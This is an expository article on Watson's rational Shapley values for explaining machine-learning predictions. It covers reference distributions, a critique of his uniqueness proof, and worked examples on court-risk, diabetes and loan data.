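# David S. Watson's rational Shapley values and decision-theoretic explanation

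## How Shapley values explain a prediction, and what they compare it with

In *Rational Shapley Values* (2022), David S. Watson of University College London proposed tailoring the explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction to what each person wants to know, believes and prefers. This raises the question of which other cases the explanation should compare the prediction with. Most explanation software settles that by default.

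Lenders, hospitals and courts use models too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. Researchers in explainable AI therefore develop methods to explain a finished model's individual outputs from the outside. One such explanation, a feature attribution, assigns each input feature (income, age, blood pressure) a number for its share in a prediction. Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In machine learning, the features replace the members and the prediction replaces the earnings.

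### The Shapley value

Take a model $f$ with $d$ features and a case $x$. Let $v(S)$, the value function, be the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the subset $S$. Learning feature $j$ as well changes that expectation by $v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)$, the marginal contribution of $j$ to $S$. The Shapley value of $j$ is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to all the subsets that leave it out:

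$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

Each weight is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ when the features are revealed one at a time in random order.

Shapley values are the only attributions with all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline, which is the average output over the comparison group.
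- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Sensitivity: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same attribution.

All four are statements about $v$, and the theorem takes $v$ as given. A model, however, needs a value for every input, so somebody has to decide what to fill in for the features outside $S$. The usual answer is to draw them from a reference distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and average the outputs. With $R$ for the absent features,

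$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x_R\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(x_S,x_R)].$$

A lender's score shows how much Shapley values depend on $\mathcal{D}$. Let the score be 2 × income + savings, in arbitrary units. An applicant with income 5 and savings 4 scores 14. In the whole population, mean income is 4 and mean savings are 5, so the baseline is 13. Learning the applicant's income first raises the expected score from 13 to 15, and learning it after the savings raises it from 12 to 14. Income adds 2 in either order, so its attribution is +2. Savings subtract 1 in either order, so their attribution is −1. The two attributions sum to 1, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline.

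Comparing the same applicant only with people the lender approved, whose mean income is 7 and mean savings 4, raises the baseline to 18. The attributions become −4 for income and 0 for savings. The model and the applicant haven't changed, but income, previously the applicant's strong point, now accounts for the whole shortfall. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) derives a shortcut for linear models with independent features, in which each attribution is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison group's mean.

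### Three reference distributions

Choosing the comparison group does not finish the job. One must also decide whether the absent features should vary freely or in step with the known ones. Watson considers three options:

- The marginal distribution, $P(X_R)$, draws the absent features without regard to the known ones.
- The conditional distribution, $P(X_R\mid x_S)$, draws them only from cases that share the known values.
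- The interventional distribution, $P(X_R\mid do(x_S))$, draws them as they would turn out if someone set the known features to their values and the effects ran their course. The *do* notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality.

When the features are independent, all three give the same answer. They differ in an extreme case of dependence. Suppose the model outputs $X_1$ and ignores $X_2$, but $X_2$ always equals $X_1$ in the data. Both features have mean 0, so the baseline is 0, and both equal 1 in the case being explained, so the prediction is 1. Once $X_1$ is known, the output is known to be 1 and learning $X_2$ adds nothing, so $X_2$ can receive credit only when it comes first in the order, which happens half the time. Its attribution is therefore half of $v(\{2\})$, the expected value of $X_1$ when only $X_2$ is known.

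| Reference distribution | $v(\{2\})$ | Attribution to $X_1$ | Attribution to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interventional, $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional, $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A thermometer illustrates the last two rows. If $X_1$ is the temperature and $X_2$ the reading, forcing the reading up does not warm the room, so $X_1$ stays at its mean. If $X_2$ is the temperature and $X_1$ the reading, warming the room changes the reading that the model uses.

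This example does not fit Watson's formal condition, under which the conditional and interventional distributions differ whenever a known feature directly or indirectly causes an absent one. If $X_2$ is known and causes $X_1$, the condition holds but the two distributions are identical. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$ instead, the condition fails but they differ. The error does not affect his method, which accepts any of the three distributions.

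The word "interventional" has different meanings in this literature. Several authors use it for the marginal version, for a reason explained in the next part, while Watson uses it for what are elsewhere called causal Shapley values.

### The dispute over the right distribution

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, now the most widely used method and software for Shapley attributions, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They defined it with the conditional distribution, but because that is hard to compute, they assumed independent features and approximated it with the marginal. When features depend on each other, the definition and the approximation give different numbers. This mismatch started an argument among later authors about which of the two to correct.

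Aas and colleagues set out to correct the approximation. In their view, $v(S)$ should be the best guess at the prediction when one knows only the features in $S$, which under squared error is the conditional mean. Features in real data are rarely independent, and Aas and colleagues warned that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even of a linear model. They extended the software with several ways to estimate the conditional distribution.

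In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued against using the conditional distribution for absent inputs. They distinguished a person's features from the numbers entered into an algorithm. Any income can be entered with any savings figure, and changing one entry doesn't change the others. Intervening on the inputs, rather than on the person, therefore leaves the absent inputs at their marginal distribution, which is why this approach is called "interventional". Their main example is a binary version of the copy example, in which the conditional distribution gives credit to a feature that the model never uses. This doesn't contradict the sensitivity property, because $v$ depends on the copy even though $f$ does not, but a person reading the attribution presumably cares about $f$.

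Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argued in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness theorem cannot justify any particular method, because there are many value functions and each has its own Shapley value. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but the conditional version still gave those seven non-zero attributions. They also found that if every value in a record occurs nowhere else in the data, using a conditional distribution taken directly from the data gives all features equal credit, because any single feature identifies the record. They proposed comparing each case with one chosen reference case instead.

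*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between the conditional and marginal routes a "catch-22". The conditional route requires modelling up to $2^d$ distributions, and its results change when an analyst counts a redundant copy of a feature as a separate player. The marginal route evaluates the model on impossible cases. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, for example, nearly every draw breaks that rule, so the explanation reflects how the model behaves where it had no training data. Slack and colleagues had already shown that someone can hide a model's discrimination from such explanations by designing it to give unbiased predictions on the impossible cases alone.

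In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues objected that the marginal version captures only direct effects and the conditional version cannot separate causes from correlations. They trained a model on bicycle rentals in Washington and compared two days in 2012 with nearly the same temperature, about 13 °C, and similar predictions (6,117 rentals on October 10 and 6,241 on December 3). The marginal version explained both predictions the same way, by temperature. The causal version also attributed part of them to the season, since 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. This version requires causal knowledge, but Heskes and colleagues used only a partial ordering, such as season before weather. They left it to future user studies to test whether it serves practitioners better.

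In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) wanted the person who receives the explanation to choose the comparison group deliberately. For example, to explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, one should compare it only with essays that got an A−. They tried this on a rejected loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and the number of recently opened accounts still had the largest attribution, at 0.11. The changes are modest, and this is one case, but someone who saw only the comparison with all applications would have dismissed three features that did separate the applicant from successful ones.

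Watson agrees with Merrick and Taly about the comparison group but does not favor one distribution overall, because he thinks each is right for a different question. He recommends the marginal for model-level explanations, which describe what the model computes, even for cases that could not exist. For system-level explanations, which also respect how features depend on each other in the world, he recommends the interventional distribution where causal knowledge is available and the conditional where it is not. The copy example supports this view, since zero is the correct answer to whether the model uses $X_2$, and a half is a reasonable answer to whether $X_2$ is informative about the output. Choosing the right distribution does not remove the practical problems that Kumar and colleagues listed, so an auditor using the marginal still gets impossible cases and a doctor using the conditional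 still has to estimate it.

Researchers have still not settled on one version. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described the marginal view as dominant in recent work and in the most common software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* described the conditional version as standard. Work on estimating the causal version also continues, for example in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025). Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, find little consensus on which formulation to deploy. Their catalogue includes one that draws values for the absent features only from cases whose model output falls in a chosen range, which is close to comparing an applicant with approved applicants. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values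 for Explainability* (2023) uses constructed functions to support a more radical criticism, that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

### Counterfactual explanations

A different kind of explanation gives no weights at all. A counterfactual explanation is a similar case, real or synthetic, for which the model gives a different output. In the standard formulation one searches the set $CF(x)$ of cases with a different output for the one nearest to $x$:

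$$x^*=\underset{\tilde{x}\in CF(x)}{\arg\min}\;\mathrm{dist}(x,\tilde{x})$$

If the lender in the earlier example approves scores of 16 and above, the applicant would have been approved with either an income of 6 or savings of 6. Both cases suggest recourse, meaning changes a person can make to get a better decision.

Attributions do not reliably show how changing a feature would change the prediction. The applicant's savings got an attribution of 0 when compared with approved applicants, yet two more units of savings would secure the loan. The zero means only that the applicant's savings match the group's average. Kumar and colleagues give a clearer example with a single feature, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. A person at $x=1$ scores 2 against a baseline of 0, so the feature's attribution is +2. That score is the maximum, so raising $x$ would lower it, although the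 positive attribution might suggest the opposite.

Watson sees two weaknesses in counterfactuals. Choosing the single nearest case is arbitrary, because measurement error, limited data and approximations in the search can easily determine which of two candidates is slightly closer, and because distance may have little to do with how much a change would burden the person. Some authors therefore generate a large and varied set, but nobody can read dozens or hundreds of cases and see what they have in common. Watson proposes gathering the cases that fit the asker's question, which he calls a relevant subspace, and summarising them with Shapley values.

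Merrick and Taly proved that, when values for the absent features are drawn from whole reference cases regardless of the known values, the Shapley value against a group is the average of the Shapley values against each member. This average can mislead when large positive and negative values cancel out. In their bicycle-rental model, such cancellation left the hour of the day with a mean attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, although it had the largest attribution in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

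### Expected utility

To say which comparison suits a given person, Watson borrows from Bayesian decision theory. An agent chooses among actions $a$ without knowing which of several hypotheses $h$ is true. Her credence $p(h\mid e)$ is her degree of belief in $h$ given evidence $e$, as a probability, and her utility $u(a,h)$ measures how good the result of $a$ is for her if $h$ holds. The expected utility of an action is

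$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,h)\mid e]=\sum_h p(h\mid e)\,u(a,h).$$

An agent is rational in Watson's sense if her preferences and credences obey the standard axioms of utility and probability. Such an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

An explanation serves as evidence in a decision. Suppose the loan applicant suspects that the lender has recorded her income wrongly, and can pay for a check. The check has a utility of 5 to her if there is an error and −2 if there is none; doing nothing has a utility of 0. At a credence of 0.2 in an error, the check has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so she doesn't ask for it. Then she sees that income has a Shapley value of −4 when she is compared with approved applicants, although she believes she earns about as much as they do. If that raises her credence to 0.5, the expected utility of the check rises to 1.5 and she should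 ask for it. The value of +2 from the comparison with the whole population might have given her no reason to ask.

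## Watson's method and the theorem behind it

By default, SHAP attributions explain the gap between one prediction and the average prediction for the whole dataset, whatever the person wanted explained. Watson objects that this is often the wrong comparison. Someone with an average credit score may want to know why she did not get a better one, but her attributions add up to about zero because her score is close to the average. Someone else may want to be compared only with people of her own age and income, but the default comparison still attributes part of the gap to those two features.

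### Explanations for a purpose

Watson traces the default to "explanatory objectivism", the view that an explanation's quality does not depend on its context. On this view, a model and a dataset are enough to compute the right explanation. He suspects it survives mainly because people think the only alternative is relativism, the view that all explanations are equally good. The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend approvingly called that position "epistemological anarchism". Watson places his own view, pragmatism, between the two. He holds that no explanation is ideal for everybody, but some are better than others for a particular person with a particular purpose. He draws on pragmatist philosophy and on social-science research into how people explain things to each other, which Tim Miller surveyed for AI researchers in 2019.

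Watson had worked out parts of this position earlier with Floridi. Their 2021 paper, *The Explanation Game*, which shares its title with Merrick and Taly's paper, describes an idealised game of questions and answers. The players look for explanations with the best trade-offs between accuracy, simplicity and relevance, where relevance is measured by expected utility. Watson and Floridi listed three reasons to explain a model: to audit it for unfairness, to validate it, and to discover something about the world. Their example of validation is an image classifier that labelled its training pictures perfectly but mislabelled every horse in a new set. It had relied on a small watermark that appeared in all the training pictures of horses and in no others. *Rational Shapley Values* adds recourse as a fourth reason and treats all four as preparation for a decision, such as whether to sue a firm,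 deploy a model or run an experiment.

The contrastive form of the question comes from *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, where Watson (2022) argued that every explanation of a prediction answers why the model gave this output rather than another. He also argued that explaining is a process in which people refine their questions as they learn, and that researchers often leave unclear whether an explanation should be true of the model or of the process that generated the data.

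### The relevant subspace

The method turns the asker's question into a set of comparison cases. Watson divides the possible outputs into $\mathcal{Y}_0$, which contains the prediction she received, and $\mathcal{Y}_1$, which contains the contrastive outcomes. She also chooses a set of features $S$ to hold fixed, which may be empty, and $R$ stands for the rest. A case $\tilde{x}$ belongs to the relevant subspace if it meets three conditions:

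- Its output lies in $\mathcal{Y}_1$.
- Its fixed features $\tilde{x}_S$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_S$. Watson suggests using the asker's own values where the data contain enough such cases. The fixed features will usually be ones she cannot change or does not want in the explanation.
- Its other features $\tilde{x}_R$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_R$, which describes how they vary given the fixed ones.

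Each condition lets her ask a more specific question. With the first alone, she can ask "Why this output rather than one in $\mathcal{Y}_1$?" The second lets her add "given my values for these features", and the third "and given certain constraints on how the others vary".

The lender example from the previous part, where the score is 2 × income + savings, shows how much the second condition can matter. The applicant has an income of 5, savings of 4 and a score of 14. Compared with all approved applicants, her attributions were −4 for income and 0 for savings. Now suppose she can't change her income soon, so she is compared only with approved applicants who also have an income of 5. If their mean savings are 7, their average score is 17, which is 3 above hers. Income now gets 0, because she and the comparison group have the same income, and savings get −3. Both explanations are correct, but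 the first suggests raising her income and the second suggests raising her savings.

For the third condition, Watson chooses the reference distribution to fit the purpose of the explanation. An auditor can use the marginal distribution even though it includes impossible cases such as teenage grandmothers, and a regulator may want to know how the model treats them. The conditional distribution suits someone who does not want to penalise a model for extrapolating badly far from its training data. It also suits tasks like image classification, where causal relations between the inputs may not apply. Discovery and planning call for the interventional distribution because both depend on real mechanisms. For this distribution Watson, like Heskes and colleagues, relies on a rough causal order, such as age and sex first, then income and savings, then credit.

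Even the interventional distribution describes the model's outputs, which can be wrong about the world. Watson retells the case of a neural network that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low probability of dying. Doctors knew that these patients were at high risk and sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention kept more of them alive. All three versions of the Shapley value average the network's predictions, so none of them would reveal by itself that asthma is dangerous; seeing that requires knowing about the intensive care.

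### Choosing a subspace by its reward

Two people with identical data may need different explanations. Watson imagines two loan applicants who match on every recorded variable and both score lower than they hoped. Each could raise their score with one more unit of education or one more unit of savings, and both options would take the same time and money. The first would like to go back to school and the second would like to save more, so which explanation is better for each depends only on their preferences.

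His other example varies beliefs instead. Two laboratories are planning expensive gene-knockout experiments to test the predictions of an algorithm that infers how genes regulate each other. Both want as many true discoveries and as few false positives as possible. One laboratory has unpublished results suggesting that one set of pathways is probably a dead end, so an explanation that features those pathways is less useful to it. SHAP would normally give the two laboratories the same attributions, just as it would the two applicants in the earlier example.

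The examples make a good case that preferences and beliefs affect which information is useful. They make a weaker case for computing separate attributions, since one could instead show both applicants both options and let each choose.

To compare subspaces, Watson gives each a reward. The reward is the expected utility of the agent's best action $a^*$ once she has seen the attributions $\phi(\tilde{z})$, where $\tilde{z}$ stands for the comparison data:

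$$r(\tilde{z})=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim p}\,[u(a^*,h)\mid\phi(\tilde{z})]=\max_a\sum_h p(h\mid\phi(\tilde{z}))\,u(a,h).$$

For the applicant who suspected an error in her recorded income, the comparison with approved applicants made the check her best action. The check had an expected utility of 1.5, so the comparison's reward is 1.5. If the comparison with the whole population leaves her credence at 0.2, her best action is to do nothing and the reward is 0.

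The rationality axiom then requires the attributions to come from a subspace that no other subspace beats. Attributions computed from a subspace $\tilde{\mathcal{Z}}$ are rational if and only if, for every alternative subspace $\mathcal{Z}'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{z}\sim\tilde{\mathcal{Z}}}[r(\tilde{z})]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\mathcal{Z}'}[r(z')].$$

In practice, nobody can search every subspace. Watson's algorithm searches a list that the user supplies:

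1. The user enters the case to explain, a utility function, a credence function and a number of candidate subspaces, each consisting of a $\mathcal{D}_S$, a $\mathcal{D}_R$ and a $\mathcal{Y}_1$.
2. The algorithm computes ordinary Shapley values against the average of the whole dataset and records their reward as a starting point.
3. For each candidate it draws comparison cases. If there are none, that candidate fails. Otherwise the algorithm computes the Shapley values against those cases and records the reward.
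4. It returns the attributions with the highest reward.

Watson leaves the choice of candidates to the user because he thinks it depends too much on context for a general rule. The user must also work out how a given set of attributions should change her credences, either by simulation or with a formula if she is willing to make assumptions about the distributions. If she can't put numbers on her utilities and credences, Watson allows her to rank the attributions informally. In his experiments, he draws the comparison cases from real data, which is fast and avoids impossible cases but leaves few cases in sparse regions.

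The method outputs the best explanation on the list, but the axiom requires a rational explanation to do at least as well as every alternative, including those the user never thought of.

### What the theorem proves

In Theorem 3.1, Watson states that rational Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy efficiency, linearity, sensitivity, symmetry and rationality, provided the relevant subspace is not empty. To prove this, he adds two steps to the known uniqueness result for ordinary Shapley values.

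The first step is an argument by contradiction that attributions from a relevant subspace are rational. Suppose some other subspace had a higher expected reward. Its attributions would then lead to a better action, so some attribution from the original subspace must have been too large or too small. Watson holds that this can only happen if $\mathcal{Y}_1$, $\mathcal{D}_S$ or $\mathcal{D}_R$ was misspecified, in which case the original subspace was not relevant after all.

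This step fails because neither utility nor credence appears in the three conditions for relevance. Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, and holds her income fixed. Income then gets an attribution of 0, which gives her no reason to suspect an error, so her credence stays at 0.2 and the reward is 0. The comparison with all approved applicants has a reward of 1.5, so her subspace meets all three conditions without having the highest reward. According to the proof, she must have specified her question wrongly, but the definition lets her choose the outcomes, the fixed features and the distribution, and contains no standard by which her choice could be wrong. The algorithm is also evidence against the proof, because ranking candidates by reward would be unnecessary if relevance already guaranteed the highest reward.

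One could fix the step by counting a subspace as relevant only if no other subspace has a higher reward. The axiom would then hold by definition, and the theorem would add nothing to it.

Uniqueness also fails, because an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes gets the same reward from every subspace. Every subspace is then rational for her, including two that give income attributions of +2 and −4. Ties can also arise when the agent has preferences. The check is worth 5 to the applicant if there is an error and −2 if there is none, so she prefers it to doing nothing only if her credence in an error exceeds 2/7. If no comparison raises her credence above 2/7, she does nothing in every case, and all the comparisons tie at 0 although their attributions differ.

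The second step of the proof is sound. Rational Shapley values use the ordinary formula, so for any fixed reference distribution they have all four classical properties, with efficiency relative to the new baseline. But if an agent picks the most rewarding comparison group separately for each of two models and for their average, the groups may differ, so the attributions for the average model need not equal the average of the other two models' attributions. The rationality axiom concerns the choice of value function, which Shapley's theorem takes as given. Watson reasonably recommends picking the comparison by its expected usefulness, but does not prove that this singles out one explanation.

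### Can the classical guarantees mislead?

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have challenged the guarantees that Watson's method inherits. They target SHAP, but their criticism concerns value functions that average the model's output, which Watson also uses. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* was an early statement of this criticism. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

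A model has two features, each equal to 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. If $x_1=1$, the output is 1. If $x_1=0$, the output is −1/2 when $x_2=0$ and 3/2 when $x_2=1$. In the case to explain, both features equal 1, so changing $x_2$ alone would not change the output. Yet $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ gets 1/4. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and learning it second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, so its contributions average 0. Learning $x_2$ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, and learning it second changes nothing, so its contributions average 1/4.

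None of this violates the classical properties. Sensitivity guarantees that a feature which never contributes gets zero, but it also allows a zero for a feature that does contribute. One can also defend the numbers as correct measures of a different quantity, how far each feature moves the expected output on average. That defence fits Watson's pragmatism well, but it is little help to a reader who takes a zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter.

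The problem also occurs when the output has no sudden jumps. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous model with a bounded rate of change in which the influential feature also gets 0 while the other gets 1/2.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, blame the value function and keep the Shapley formula. They set $v(S)=1$ if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the output, and $v(S)=0$ otherwise. In the example, this gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ an attribution of 0. A feature now gets zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output.

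The corrected attributions always add up to 1 and are never negative, so a loan applicant could not tell from them how far her score fell short or which features pulled it down. With numerical outputs, someone must also decide how close two outputs have to be to count as the same. Létoffé and colleagues set this tolerance at 0.5 in their example and treat outputs exactly 0.5 apart as the same. Under that rule, 1 and 3/2 are the same output, so fixing $x_2$ at 1 also guarantees the result and each feature should get 1/2. Their stated conclusion requires a tolerance slightly below 0.5. The 2026 overview avoids this error by requiring equal outputs, but the corrected attributions still jump from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) at the threshold.

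It is less clear how often the problem arises in real models. Létoffé and colleagues ran the SHAP software on all 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees from their earlier critique. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of those inputs. A version that scores only whether the output stays the same made no such mistakes, though they don't claim that it never could. On larger models, they compared SHAP's top-ranked features with those of their own tool, nuSHAP, using an overlap measure from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data and 0.0 for a neural network on handwritten digits. They report "essentially no correlation", which overstates the disagreement on the simplest datasets. A low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two tools measure different things.

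Watson would address this by changing the comparison group. The table shows this change applied to the two-feature example, with absent values drawn from whole comparison cases. The conditional version cannot be computed for the last three rows because no case in those groups has $x_1=1$.

| Comparison group | Baseline | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cases | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
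| Cases with any other output | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The case with output 3/2 | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| The case with output −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Asking "Why 1 rather than 3/2?" puts all the weight on $x_1$, as the critics would want. Asking "Why 1 rather than anything else?" gives a worse result than the default, and asking "Why 1 rather than −1/2?" gives $x_2$ twice the credit of $x_1$, although changing $x_1$ alone would have been enough. Létoffé and colleagues report a similar result in an appendix, where comparison with a single reference case gives the influential feature 0 and the other feature 1. A better-chosen comparison group can therefore help, but it can't guarantee that influential features rank first. Choosing the group by its reward doesn't solve this problem, because an asker who reads a zero as "no influence" will make the same mistake in the credences she uses to calculate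 the reward.

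## What the method did on court, medical and credit data

Watson demonstrated the method on three public datasets, using one for auditing, one for discovery and one for recourse. For each, he trained a model and explained a group of its predictions twice, first with the default comparison and then with a comparison group he chose. He then invented a person with a decision to make and assigned that person utilities, without involving real users. His Oxford thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), describes the same demonstrations at greater length.

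### Auditing a court risk score

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Judges in nine US states use its scores when deciding whether to grant bail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was biased against African Americans, and later analyses have not always agreed. The makers have not released their code or training data, so Watson trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to imitate the scores. He used records of 5,278 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, with five features: age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony, race and sex.

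Watson explained the forest's scores for the 264 defendants in the top 5%. About 94% of them were Black, against 60% of all defendants. He compared them with the 356 defendants who were at most 33 years old, had at least one prior offence and scored in the bottom half. Of these, 48% were Black. The attributions were much like the default ones, with age and prior offences generally the largest, but the average attribution to race was slightly higher. The gap in race attributions between Black and white defendants was also wider (t = 3.874, p < 0.001, with the marginal distribution). Watson takes this as stronger evidence of racial bias than the default comparison gives.

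The average could have risen only because the racial mix of the comparison group changed. Suppose the forest just added $\beta$ points to every Black defendant's score. With the marginal distribution, the average attribution to race would be $(0.94-0.60)\beta=0.34\beta$ in the default comparison and $(0.94-0.48)\beta=0.46\beta$ in the new one, although the forest treats race the same way in both. The gap between Black and white defendants would be $\beta$ both times, so the change in racial mix cannot widen it. The wider gap is therefore more informative than the higher average. It suggests that race makes more difference to the forest's score for people who resemble the comparison group, which an auditor would want to know. However, only about 16 of the 264 high-risk defendants were white, so the average for white defendants is based on very few people.

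Neither result shows that COMPAS itself uses race. The forest explained only about 54% of the variation in the scores, and COMPAS draws on information that the dataset lacks. If that information is correlated with race, a forest with race among its inputs will use race as a substitute for the missing information. Watson warns in the thesis that his conclusions apply only to his approximation.

### Explaining a diabetes prognosis

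The second dataset contains the age, sex, body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and six blood measurements of 442 diabetes patients. Watson fitted a linear model to predict how far the disease would progress in a year, and explained the predictions for the worst tenth of patients, those with a predicted score of 265 or more.

Total cholesterol received large attributions with the marginal reference distribution and almost none with the other two, because it is strongly correlated with the other cholesterol measurements. Watson then compared the patients with older men, a group at higher risk. The attributions to age and sex moved towards zero, while those to BMI and blood pressure stayed large. He considers this an improvement, since patients can do something about their weight and blood pressure.

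He next imagines two high-risk patients, Bert and Ernie, whose records are identical. Bert can't imagine living without bread, pasta and potatoes, while Ernie eats meat at every meal. Watson gives them different attributions, both computed with the conditional distribution:

| Patient | BMI | Blood pressure | Sum over all ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert | 94.9 | 29.2 | 146.1 |
| Ernie | 42.6 | 66.9 | 129.0 |

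Both men have the same prediction, so the sums imply that the average score in Ernie's comparison group was about 17 points higher than in Bert's. Watson does not say who was in either group, so a reader can't reproduce the two sets of attributions or see how the men's tastes led to them.

According to Watson, the attributions point Bert towards a low-fat diet, which he calls slightly better for losing weight, and Ernie towards a low-carbohydrate diet, which he says also lowers blood pressure. The trial he cites, *Long-term effects of a very-low-carbohydrate weight loss diet* (2009), supports neither claim. Its researchers randomly assigned 118 people with abdominal obesity to one of the two diets for a year, and 69 finished. The low-carbohydrate group lost 14.5 kg on average and the low-fat group 11.5 kg, but the difference was not statistically significant. Blood pressure fell regardless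 of the diet. Another randomised trial, *Weight and metabolic outcomes after 2 years*, gives the blood-pressure claim some support. Weight loss did not differ between the diets, but diastolic pressure fell further on the low-carbohydrate diet in the first six months.

### Explaining a loan refusal

The credit example is the best argument for changing the comparison group. Watson used 1,000 German loan applications and seven features: age, gender, marital status, job, savings, loan amount and loan duration. About 70% of the applications were successful. Because lending to a bad customer costs a bank more than turning away a good one, he set the model's approval threshold at a predicted probability of 0.74.

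That left 189 borderline applicants with predictions from 0.70 to just under 0.74. The average prediction was 0.70, so their default attributions must add up to between 0 and 0.04, which doesn't explain the refusal. Watson instead compared them with the top quarter of applicants, whose predictions were 0.76 or higher.

The default attributions can still be useful to such an applicant, although Watson calls them pointless. Even when they sum to nearly zero, one of them can be large and negative, which shows her weakest point. Watson also reports that the default and new attributions looked fairly similar for this group, apart from the shift in the baseline.

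One of the borderline applicants, whom he calls Ruth, is 26 and has a predicted probability of 0.73. She wants to buy a house quickly. Watson compared her with successful applicants who shared her demographic characteristics and obtained these attributions:

| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0 |
| Marital status | 0 |
| Age | −0.168 |
| Loan amount | 0.061 |
| Loan duration | −0.115 |
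| Savings | 0.013 |
| Job | 0.128 |

The units are logits, the natural logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. Watson points out that the loan's duration, which was about twice the group's average, lowered Ruth's score. He also notes that the size of her loan helped her slightly even though it was above the group's average, and that she might not have guessed this from the successful applications.

However, her age has the largest negative attribution. If everyone in the comparison group had been 26, age would have received 0, as gender and marital status did. Watson must have matched her age loosely or not at all, so the main reason in her explanation is something she can't change.

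The attributions also have an odd total, −0.081. Ruth's probability of 0.73 is 0.995 in logits, so the baseline is 1.076, or a probability of about 0.746. That is below 0.76, the cutoff Watson used to define the top quarter, and rounding in her score is too small to explain the difference. The baseline is possible if he counted everyone above 0.74 as successful for this example, but then the average member of the group barely qualified.

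Ruth is 0.051 logits short of the threshold. If shortening the loan to the group's average removed the whole 0.115 penalty, the bank would approve her. But attributions don't reliably predict the effect of such a change, and Watson does not report the model's prediction for her with a shorter loan.

### Whether the explanations could change a decision

Watson's reward depends on the person's best action after seeing the attributions, and readers can use his utility tables to check which action that is. Below, $p$ is the person's credence in the favourable hypothesis: that COMPAS is biased, that the patient's predicted score falls below 265, or that Ruth's prediction reaches 0.74.

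| Person | Action | Utility if the hypothesis is true | Utility if it is false | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Sue | 5 | −1 | $6p-1$ |
| Defendant | Don't sue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bert | Low-fat diet | 5 | −1 | $6p-1$ |
| Bert | Low-carbohydrate diet | 1 | −6 | $7p-6$ |
| Ernie | Low-fat diet | 1 | −6 | $7p-6$ |
| Ernie | Low-carbohydrate diet | 5 | −1 | $6p-1$ |
| Ruth | Increase savings | 1 | −2 | $3p-2$ |
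| Ruth | Borrow less | 2 | −1 | $3p-1$ |
| Ruth | Repay sooner | 2 | −1 | $3p-1$ |

The defendant is a 21-year-old Black man with one prior offence and a score in the highest risk group, who is considering suing the makers of COMPAS. Suing is his best action whenever his credence $p$ that COMPAS is biased exceeds 1/6. Watson assumes that he starts with a credence of 1/2, which gives suing an expected reward of 2, so he would sue without any explanation. The default attributions and the new ones both recommend suing. Watson prefers the new ones because they raise the defendant's credence in bias further, and with it the expected reward. But greater confidence does not change his decision or improve his chances in court.

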